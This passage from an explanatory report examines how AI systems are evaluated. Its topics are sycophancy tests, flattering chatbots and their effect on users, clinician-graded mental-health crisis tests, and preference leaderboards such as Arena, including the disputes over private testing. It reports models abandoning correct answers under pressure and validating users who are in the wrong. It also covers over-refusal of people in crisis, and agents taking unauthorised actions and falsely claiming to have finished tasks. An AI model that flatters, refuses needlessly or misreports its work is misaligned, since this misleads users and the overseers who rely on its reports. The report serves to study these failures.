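None of OpenAI's release checks specifically measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

A program can measure sycophancy by making comparisons that an ordinary user never sees. It can challenge a correct answer several times and record whether the model abandons it. It can also describe the same quarrel from each person's side and check whether the model tells both that they did nothing wrong. This second test can detect sycophancy even when each reply looks reasonable on its own.

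Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran tests of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They tested the model without special instructions and with instructions to put accuracy first, to be gently supportive, or to agree with the user even at the expense of the facts.

| Result | Accuracy first | No instructions | Gently supportive | Strongly agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
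| Correct on a general knowledge test | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Correct after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Told both sides of a quarrel that they were not at fault | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |

The general knowledge scores are almost identical, although the strongly agreeable version gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure. OpenAI could therefore have learned very little about flattery from good results in mathematics and coding. Those tests did not cover flattery, regardless of how fluently the model wrote.

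A sycophancy test would probably have detected the change in April, but OpenAI would also have needed a limit on how much sycophancy it would accept. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the March version OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A test that only compares each new version with the previous one can pass a series of small increases that add up to a large one.

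### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its account of 2 May, it also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give spot checks more weight, and let some volunteers try certain updates early. It said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B results were good.

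There is evidence that OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes figures from the system card for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. On a fixed set of messages meant to elicit sycophancy, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* introduced a test for emotional reliance, which the release process had not covered in May.

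The company made these measurements itself, and we cannot tell from them whether a bad result would stop a popular update. The commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, and daily return was one of the measures on which HH had done so well.

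### Whether people prefer to be flattered

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive experiments on how flattery affects users, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with people who had answered similar requests for advice, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On 2,000 posts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

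The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that endorsed their actions or one that did not.

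After the live conversation, people who had used the sycophantic model felt more strongly that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many participants called such models "objective" or "fair".

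Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a warm, human tone caused the effect. Making the writing friendlier or more machine-like did not significantly change how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. The effect seems to have come from the agreement itself, which suggests that changing a sycophantic model's tone would not be enough to fix the problem.

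However, the comparison was between approval and disapproval, with no neutral model. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) adds a neutral option. In one of its experiments, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

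More flattery does not always raise users' ratings. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss political and social questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On five-point scales, the version told to put accuracy first averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the model without instructions. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the model without instructions, possibly because that model was already quite agreeable. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a small difference.

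People therefore trusted the accuracy-first version less, although it was the most reliable under pressure. The researchers measured reliability and trust on different tasks, and they could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of a cooler tone. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written. A judge model's quality scores for the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

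Some users notice flattery and rate the model lower for it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) includes complaints from people who felt that ChatGPT's praise had become meaningless because the model would validate any position. Others welcomed the support. An average rating combines both groups, so a company that looks only at that number can miss the users who noticed the problem.

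### How current models score

Sycophancy tests now give very different impressions depending on what they measure. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), which tested 17 models, the share of topics on which a model reversed its position ranged from 5.3% for Google's Gemini-3-Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B, a small open model. More capable models generally did better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5.

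*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring results from a harder test. A simulated user pursues a plan over five messages, adapting to each reply. For example, the user might insist, without new evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A judge model then reads the whole conversation. The eight widely used models in the study tended to give way to the user under this pressure.

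The test does not measure how often the models flatter people in ordinary use. The researchers built two versions of each scenario. If only one made a DeepSeek model fail, they kept that one. A conversation also counts as a failure if even one clause needs repair.

Pulipaka and colleagues also score separately whether the model acknowledges the user's feelings without exaggerating them or taking over the user's decisions. When told to put accuracy first, the models over-corrected and became cold. A company that tested only for sycophancy could therefore replace a flattering model with a dismissive one and record the change as an improvement.

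## Conversations with people in crisis, graded by clinicians

Safety tests that measure refusal rate, the share of risky messages a model declines to answer, can also give a dismissive model a high score. Counting refusals makes some sense for requests to write scam messages, where a refusal does little harm to an honest user, but much less for messages about suicide or self-harm, because many of the people who send them need a reply.

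Suppose a test scores models by how often they refuse to answer 100 messages that mention self-harm. Twenty ask for dangerous information, 50 come from people in distress, and 30 come from students, worried parents and others with an ordinary reason to ask. A model that refuses all 100 gets a perfect score without helping anyone. Another model withholds the dangerous information but talks to everyone, and tells people at risk where to find help. It refuses 20% of the messages at most, so it scores far lower.

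Anthropic's research post *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's reply makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic regards turning away a user in crisis as a failure in itself.

Anthropic recommends that testers also count overrefusals, in which a model turns down a request it should have answered. It had already done so for an earlier generation of its models. Its test messages included clearly dangerous requests from people in crisis, harmless requests on subjects such as suicide-prevention research, and ambiguous messages such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately to the clearly dangerous requests 98.6%, 98.7% and 99.3% of the time,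 respectively. None of them refused more than 0.075% of the harmless requests.

A model that refused everything could not get those results, but they make it very hard to tell one model from another. Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, lists this problem among the common faults of such tests. The results also covered only single messages, and people in crisis often reveal their situation gradually.

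### When every reply looks acceptable

Some users work toward a harmful answer in stages. The Indian newspaper Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who is planning a romance scam but claims to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they show that the user intends to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has one model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes. The tested model fails the conversation if any of its replies is inappropriate.

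This is a much stricter standard than an average over separate messages. If a model handled 98.6% of messages appropriately and its mistakes were unrelated, it would get through 20 messages without a mistake only about 75% of the time. This is not a forecast, because most messages in a real conversation are easier than the ones in Anthropic's test. But a model with an almost perfect score on single messages could still fail in many conversations.

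Even the stricter rule depends on how the grader reads each reply. Suppose a woman whose marriage has just ended talks to a chatbot most evenings for two weeks. She says she can't sleep, and it suggests a regular bedtime. A few days later she says her friends are tired of hearing about the divorce, and it tells her she can talk to it whenever she likes. When she mentions her sister has taken her dog for good, it says finding him a loving home must be a relief. Finally, she asks for help with a letter thanking her brothers for everything, and it writes a warm one.

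A grader who saw any one of these replies alone would probably pass it. But the messages, read in order, show someone who is sleeping badly, withdrawing from friends, giving away a pet and perhaps saying goodbye. There may be an innocent explanation, such as having to rehome a dog after a divorce, but the chatbot never asked. A refusal rate cannot measure this failure, because she asked for nothing a model should refuse.

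A clinician reading the whole exchange would probably want the chatbot to ask her directly whether she was thinking about suicide. *VERA-MH* (2026), an automated test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, has separate scores for noticing possible risk and for asking questions to confirm it. Its other three scores cover guiding the person to human care, supporting them in conversation and staying within the limits of what an AI should do. Clinicians helped write the criteria.

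Earlier messages can also make good advice dangerous. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks about losing weight after describing a history of disordered eating. Tips on diet and exercise would normally be reasonable, but they could harm this user.

False beliefs can grow in the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a frightened user who, many messages into a conversation, believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model's reply acknowledges the fear but states clearly that no aircraft can do this. A worse chatbot could strengthen the belief without stating anything false, for instance by asking interested questions about the aircraft night after night.

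Growing dependence is even harder to see in a single message. OpenAI's internal guide distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that damages a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. When the chatbot told the divorced woman that she could talk to it whenever she liked, the offer sounded kind, but she had just said that she was losing her friends, so it could have encouraged her to depend on the chatbot instead.

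### OpenAI's clinicians and their grades

OpenAI published these examples on 27 October 2025 to explain an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from the company's network of nearly 300 clinicians had contributed. Each did at least one task, such as writing ideal replies, analysing or rating the models' replies, or giving general advice.

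Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to conversations involving serious mental health situations, comparing the updated model with GPT-4o, whose replies had become flattering after an update in April. OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, measuring how often the updated model and the August version of GPT-5 followed the company's guides to good and bad behaviour.

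| Area | Replies clinicians reviewed | Clinicians: fall in undesired replies | Automatic test: August version compliant | Automatic test: updated version compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' figures are relative reductions, and OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates with them. A 39% reduction could mean that undesired replies fell from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. Because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, even the underlying rates would not show how common undesired replies are in ordinary use.

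The automatic tests found larger improvements than clinicians did. In the automatic test on psychosis and mania, the share of replies that did not comply fell from 73% to 8%, a relative fall of 89%, while clinicians found a fall of 39%. For emotional reliance, the automatic test found a fall of 94% and clinicians found one of 42%. The two results were fairly close only for suicide and self-harm, at 61% and 52%.

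The different starting points make the gap more puzzling. OpenAI had already claimed that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the clinicians, whose baseline was the older, weaker GPT-4o, should have found the larger improvement. The two methods used different conversations, which may account for some of the gap. OpenAI also used the same guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the automatic tests may have rewarded the model for learning the guides' standards, while clinicians can object to a reply for reasons the guides don't cover.

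OpenAI also estimated from real conversations that poor replies had fallen by 65% for severe symptoms and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It first had to find the relevant conversations, which are rare. It estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in a million, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a detector found 80% of those 1,500 people and wrongly flagged 0.5% of everyone else, it would flag 1,200 people who showed the signs and about 5,000 who did not. The divorced woman said nothing explicit, so she would not be among the 1,500.

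A later update addresses cases more like hers. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes short notes that a model writes about signs of serious danger, so that ChatGPT can consider them in a later chat. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and clinicians advised on when to create them and how long to use them. In internal tests across several chats with GPT-5.5 Instant, the rate of safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to other people. In long single conversations, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively.

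OpenAI again left out the underlying rates, and it reported no clinicians' grades for these replies. The figures also don't form a trend with the earlier ones. In October 2025 the company estimated that its models were over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, which would make a 50% improvement on the same test impossible. OpenAI warns that measurements from different times may not be comparable.

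### How often clinicians disagree

Pairs of OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable in 71 to 77% of cases, which the company describes as "fair" reliability. The verdict on roughly one reply in four therefore depended on who was grading. If each clinician had called half the replies undesirable, Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54.

Disagreement on this scale can make an improvement look smaller than it is. If every reply had a correct verdict and each clinician got it wrong at random 15% of the time, two clinicians would agree on 74.5% of replies, which is within OpenAI's range. If the true share of undesired replies then fell from 40% to 10%, these clinicians would report a fall from 43% to 22%. A 75% reduction would look like a 49% reduction, so random grading errors may explain part of the gap between the clinicians' results and those of the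 automatic tests.

But clinicians probably don't disagree at random. In one reply that OpenAI published as a good example, the model tells a user who prefers talking to AI over people that it is there to add to the good things other people offer, not to replace them. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. One clinician might see that question as a useful way to understand the user, while another might see it as an invitation to keep talking to the machine.

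*K-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots in high-risk mental health conversations, found that clinicians agreed least on the severity of risk. Their severity ratings matched exactly in 75.3% of comparisons overall, with 83.9% agreement for self-harm but only 65.7% for suicide. Agreement was 82.1% on whether the chatbot had explored the risk and 98.2% on one other part of the rubric.

The low figure for suicide matters because the right reply depends on how serious the danger is. A clinician who thinks a user is sad but safe may pass a reply that offers sympathy and suggests seeing a doctor. A colleague who thinks the same user is in immediate danger would fail it for not urging emergency help. Averaging their grades would hide their disagreement about the user, so a developer would not know what to change.

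Clear written criteria seem to help clinicians rate conversations consistently. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), experienced, licensed clinicians separately rated simulated conversations using the VERA-MH criteria, and their ratings were generally consistent. But this shows only that they applied the criteria in the same way, and clinicians with different training might have written different criteria.

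### Automatic tests built on clinicians' criteria

Clinicians cannot read every conversation a developer wants to test, so several projects use judge models to apply the clinicians' criteria. Anthropic's November post recommends checking these judges against human experts. Its guidance on wellbeing tests adds that researchers should publish the level of agreement, read some transcripts themselves and avoid having a model grade itself or related models.

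In VERA-MH, a judge model reads a conversation and gives it five scores. Each score is either best practice, flawed but with little potential for harm, high potential for harm, or "not relevant". When the judge disagreed with clinicians in the 2026 validation study, it most often chose high potential for harm where they chose best practice. Government testers found the opposite problem in judges of AI agents, which were too lenient.

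An overly strict judge in a safety test can penalise the replies that clinicians want. If it scores a chatbot's frank question about suicide as dangerous, for example, a developer could raise the score by making the chatbot more evasive. The validation study also found that the judge's agreement with clinicians varied from one chatbot to another, so a ranking of chatbots could partly reflect how well the judge scores replies in each one's style.

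K-Bench reports a closer match between its judge and clinicians. Its rubric has 107 questions for each conversation, 20 on each of four kinds of risk and 27 on the conversation as a whole. The researchers combined 478 sets of clinicians' ratings by taking the most common answer to each question, and the principal investigator and a research associate reviewed ties and discrepancies. The judge matched these combined answers more consistently than the clinicians had matched one another.

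A consensus is easier to match than one person's ratings, as in the comparisons of safety judges, so this result does not make the judge better than a clinician. "Not applicable" also counts as a valid answer, and it may be easy to agree on when a conversation has nothing to do with a particular risk. Where clinicians hold two reasonable views, a developer can learn nothing about the minority view from a judge that matches the majority perfectly.

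Tests also differ in how much of a conversation affects the score. *DistressBench* (2026) uses up to three user messages per conversation. The judge reads any earlier exchanges for context but scores only the last reply. A chatbot that ignored a sign of danger in its second reply and recovered in its third could get full marks but would fail under Anthropic's rule.

Three messages is also short compared with real conversations. K-Bench checked its simulated patients against 50 real conversations between users and a voice-based service called Amanda. Those conversations averaged 23 user turns (1,151 in total), although spoken turns may be shorter than typed ones. The researchers concluded that the simulated patients were realistic, but simulated patients may still fail to predict how real people will fare, as in the medical trial.

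### What the transcripts leave out

OpenAI calls its graders independent, but it recruited them, defined what counted as a good reply and published the results. Clinicians from the same network wrote ideal replies and rated the models, and OpenAI does not say whether the raters knew which model had written a reply. The published improvement therefore shows how well the model met a standard that the company and its advisers developed together, though nothing here suggests that the clinicians graded dishonestly.

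Outside tests can reduce the problem. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude through its app and website, as the public would use it. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude offered help, including a direct way to call or text the 988 crisis line, and maintained this response when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. A test of the model alone could miss features like that link. Anthropic is also offering $5 million for outside researchers to build wellbeing tests. The researchers will work independently and publish the tests for any developer to use, but Anthropic has an interest in the results.

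Neither clinicians nor judge models can tell from a transcript what happened to the user afterwards. They can see that a chatbot offered a helpline number, but not whether the person called it. VERA-MH explicitly tests safety, not whether a chatbot treats anyone effectively. To learn what happened to users, researchers would have to follow them over time, but they could not ethically assign someone at risk of suicide to a chatbot they believed was unsafe. They could ask willing users of existing chatbots weeks later whether they had sought help, but those who fared worst would probably be the least likely to answer.

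## Public leaderboards built on people's preferences

Clinicians can read only a limited number of conversations, and the developer usually chooses which ones. On public leaderboards, very large numbers of ordinary users choose which of two replies they prefer. The best-known is Arena, where a visitor types any request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one or for a tie. The site started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. In a press release, LMArena (2026) claimed more than 5 million users a month.

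### From paired votes to a ranking

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would be unfair to those that happened to face strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength, π, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, A is 1.5 times as strong as B. If B also wins 60% of its votes against model C, A is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as strong as C. A should then win 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%, of votes against C, even if no one has compared the two directly.

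Real votes never fit together this neatly, so a program searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Arena publishes the results on a scale taken from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points just over 51%.

The basic formula does not allow for ties. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used a version that does for their HUMAINE study. If h is the first model's advantage over the second, and v is people's tendency to declare a tie on a particular question, then

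P(tie) = v / (e^h + e^−h + v)

The chance that the first model wins is e^h divided by the same total. When two models are equally good, h is 0 and both exponentials equal 1, so the chance of a tie is v / (2 + v). A tie rate of 10% then means v is about 0.22, and a rate of 65% means v is about 3.7.

If one model is slightly better and wins 60% of the votes that have a winner, 100 votes would give about 54 wins, 36 losses and 10 ties when v is 0.22. When v is 3.7, they would give about 21 wins, 14 losses and 65 ties. A tie suggests that the two models are close but does not help show which is ahead, so researchers would need about two and a half times as many votes in the second case to get the same number with a winner.

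### Ties on trust and safety

These two tie rates are the HUMAINE study's main result for safety. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two of 28 models, side by side, for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie on four qualities and on the conversation as a whole.

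Participants declared a tie on the overall winner in 10% of comparisons, but they did so in 65% on "trust, ethics and safety", which also covered reliability and transparency. Communication style, which is visible in the response itself, produced ties in only 17 to 20% of comparisons, depending on the age group. For task performance and reasoning, the tie rate rose from 32% among the youngest participants to 39% among the oldest.

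The two main figures show that safety can have had little influence on the overall votes. If 65% of comparisons were ties on trust and only 10% were ties overall, then in at least 55% of comparisons people picked an overall winner while rating the two models equal on trust, so something other than trust must have decided those votes.

Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations may not give people enough information to judge safety. The first is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models often differ widely when they are tested for one particular failure, as the European Broadcasting Union's journalists found when they checked the sourcing of news answers.

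The researchers lean toward the second explanation. A Prolific researcher makes the same argument in TechRadar's *AI's biggest blind spot isn't politics, it's your health*, writing that situations that really test a model's ethics rarely come up in everyday chats. But the article also reports that health was the most common subject, and many of those conversations concerned mental health or specific medical conditions. Some of them probably gave the models a chance to fail, and participants may not have recognised the failures, for instance when two confident replies left out the same warning and so looked equally safe.

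Comparing tie rates across topics could help distinguish these possibilities. If safety rarely comes up, people should declare fewer ties on trust after talking about their health than about sport. If people cannot recognise failures, the two rates should be similar. The researchers have published their data, so others may be able to check this.

### Who votes

A model's rank also depends on who is voting. In the HUMAINE study, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. A leaderboard with mostly young voters would give older people poor guidance about this model.

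Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, and the researchers estimated a 95.6% probability that it really was the favourite. It came only 13th on HELM, a collection of automated benchmarks from Stanford University. Petrova and colleagues see this as evidence of a gap between technical accuracy and what people like. The two rankings probably cover different sets of models, so the places are not strictly comparable, and neither ranking shows whether Gemini was safe.

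All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to study participants and supplied the people for this study. The company stands to gain if developers conclude that a paid, representative panel is better than a crowd of anonymous volunteers. That is a reason to be cautious about the paper's criticism of rival leaderboards. There is less reason to be cautious about the tie rate on safety, because that result is unfavorable to Prolific's own method.

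### Length, formatting and tone

Arena's voters are anonymous volunteers, and the site's operators have studied what sways them. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the leaderboard, asked why some small models ranked so high. It added four features of each pair of replies to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the differences in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. This allowed it to estimate how much each feature contributed to winning, alongside the strength of each model.

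The researchers divided each difference by the total for the two replies, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts much less between replies of 500 and 520 tokens than between replies of 20 and 40.

Length had the strongest effect, about eight times that of lists, which ranked second. Correcting for all four features changed some models' rankings considerably.

| Model | Rank from votes alone | Rank after correcting for style |
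|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Human voters may therefore be more influenced by length than the safety judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested. But those researchers lengthened the replies deliberately, while LMSYS only observed which replies won. Long replies may win because they contain more useful information, and the correction doesn't separate this from a preference for length itself. If one reply about the rent grant is longer because it includes the 30-day deadline, the correction removes some of the credit that reply deserves.

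In a later analysis, Arena also corrected its ranking for the number of emoji and the tone of each reply, as labelled by a Gemini model. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 100 points. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the corrected ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Positive replies may have won partly because users like flattery, although the warmer replies could also have come from better models. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the model to make fun of them.

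### The Llama 4 entry

The experimental Maverick had already caused a dispute. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, in an announcement that Willison quotes. The version that people could download for free was different from the one that had earned the score.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version of Maverick "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the paired comparisons. In these, the model consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted replies, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). The downloadable version ranked well behind the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on LMArena, according to AINews' *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls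 Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*.

Meta said it experiments with many versions of its models. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges, despite its headline, that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included "Experimental".

People who compared the replies preferred the customised version, and nothing in these accounts suggests that their votes were fake. The public was misled only about which model those voters had preferred. The downloadable version's low rank suggests that a company can raise a model's rank a lot by training it to suit voters' taste.

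### Private tests and published scores

The same month, researchers from Cohere and several universities and institutes published a broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). They saw private testing as the main problem. They found that some companies could enter several unnamed versions of a model, see the scores and publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

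Picking the best of many scores gives a company an advantage even when the versions are identical. If it enters ten copies of a model whose true score is 1200, and chance gives the measured scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will average about 1215. With 27 copies, the highest score will average about 1220.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard with two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true but does not answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one.

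Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much a model's score rises when its developer tests several versions. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions vary, which the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new users vote on the released model.

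New votes remove the effect of luck but not the effect of choosing the version that voters like best. The researchers replied that real versions often differ in ability, according to The Decoder. In their second experiment, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena thinks it is good that companies can find their best model this way, which is reasonable as long as voters notice everything that matters. But if 27 versions differ in both friendliness and safety, and voters mostly notice friendliness, private testing will help a company choose the friendliest version, whether or not it is safe.

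Companies can also train their models on the site's data to score higher on its leaderboard. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena. They trained a small model on three mixtures of data and compared its answers with those of a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. Without Arena data, their model won 23.5% of the comparisons. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9%, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

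LMArena replied that a judge model, not people, had scored these answers, so the experiment did not show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. This is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but Arena data probably still helps, partly because users repeat prompts. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received from the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

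Other parts of the dispute are about definitions. LMArena objected to a claim that open models had received only 8.8% of the data, saying the figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The paper estimates that less open models with downloadable weights received another 29.7%, for a total of almost 39%.

Singh and colleagues also found that the site had stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement matters because the Bradley-Terry calculation assumes that votes come from similar contests. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that was good at other languages but retired early would keep a score based mostly on English prompts.

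Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Cohere competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed Cohere's models too rarely, while LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena also said that any company could test privately and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025.

### Arena in 2026

The site, now a company called Arena, has adopted some of the critics' proposals. In its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena promises a public list of retired models. A company that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena will remove the entry if the company does not release that model. If a company has tested a model anonymously, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version.

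These rules would probably have prevented the confusion over Llama 4. But a company can still choose among many versions, because Arena allows multiple private tests, sets no fixed limit on them and gives the results only to the company. The critics had asked Arena to limit each company to about three versions at a time and to publish every score.

Arena continues to correct for biases in its votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. In these votes, people favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to. Arena adjusted its calculation for both tendencies, as it had done for length.

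The company has since begun to measure more than votes. In June it launched a ranking of agents based on users' behaviour, such as whether they download the files an agent produces or ask it to try again. In October it added an Alignment Index, which measures failures in real agent sessions, including unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* quotes a statement from Arena that the world needs a neutral third party to measure how safe AI is once real people are using it.

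Arena's neutrality is open to question because it sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Its annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. Several models from OpenAI, which uses Arena's evaluations, led the first, preliminary alignment ranking. This does not show that the ranking is biased, but outsiders will need enough of the data to check it.

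Measuring failures directly also brings back the problem of detecting them. Until October, Arena used simple rules to decide whether an agent's typed commands had failed, which sometimes counted correct tests as failures and missed real errors. When Arena replaced the rules with a judge model and changed the scoring formula, many agents' positions shifted.

### What a preference vote can measure

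Preference votes are a good way to find out which model people like to use for everyday requests. Voters bring their own questions, so the test covers things that no benchmark author would have thought to include. Voters also find it easy to choose between answers. If a company wants to know which of two assistants explains things more clearly or has a more pleasant manner, a few thousand votes from the right people are probably the best evidence it can get.

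Seeing two replies side by side can expose an omission. If only one of two chatbots mentions the 30-day deadline for the rent grant, the man who lost his job learns that there may be a deadline and can vote for the reply that mentioned it. If both leave it out, he has no reason to suspect there is one. If one gives 30 days and the other 90, he knows that one is wrong but not which.

Rare dangerous answers would barely change a model's score even if voters noticed every one and voted against it. Suppose two models are equally pleasant, but one gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 100 conversations and the other in 1 of every 1,000. The safer model would win only about 50.5% of the votes. That is a lead of about 3 points, which is smaller than a 20-point margin of error and about one-thirtieth of the lead associated with a cheerful tone.

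Voters may also reward unsafe behaviour. If someone asks for a text message that pretends to come from a bank, and one model refuses while the other writes a convincing message, they will probably vote for the message. It would harm the bank customer who receives it, and that person doesn't take part in the vote.

Petrova and colleagues suggest keeping paired comparisons but giving people a scenario, such as asking for advice on a sensitive or high-stakes subject. This would solve the problem of rarity, because every comparison would involve a possible failure. It would work only if the people comparing the replies could recognise a bad answer.

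## Raters persuaded by fluent wrong answers

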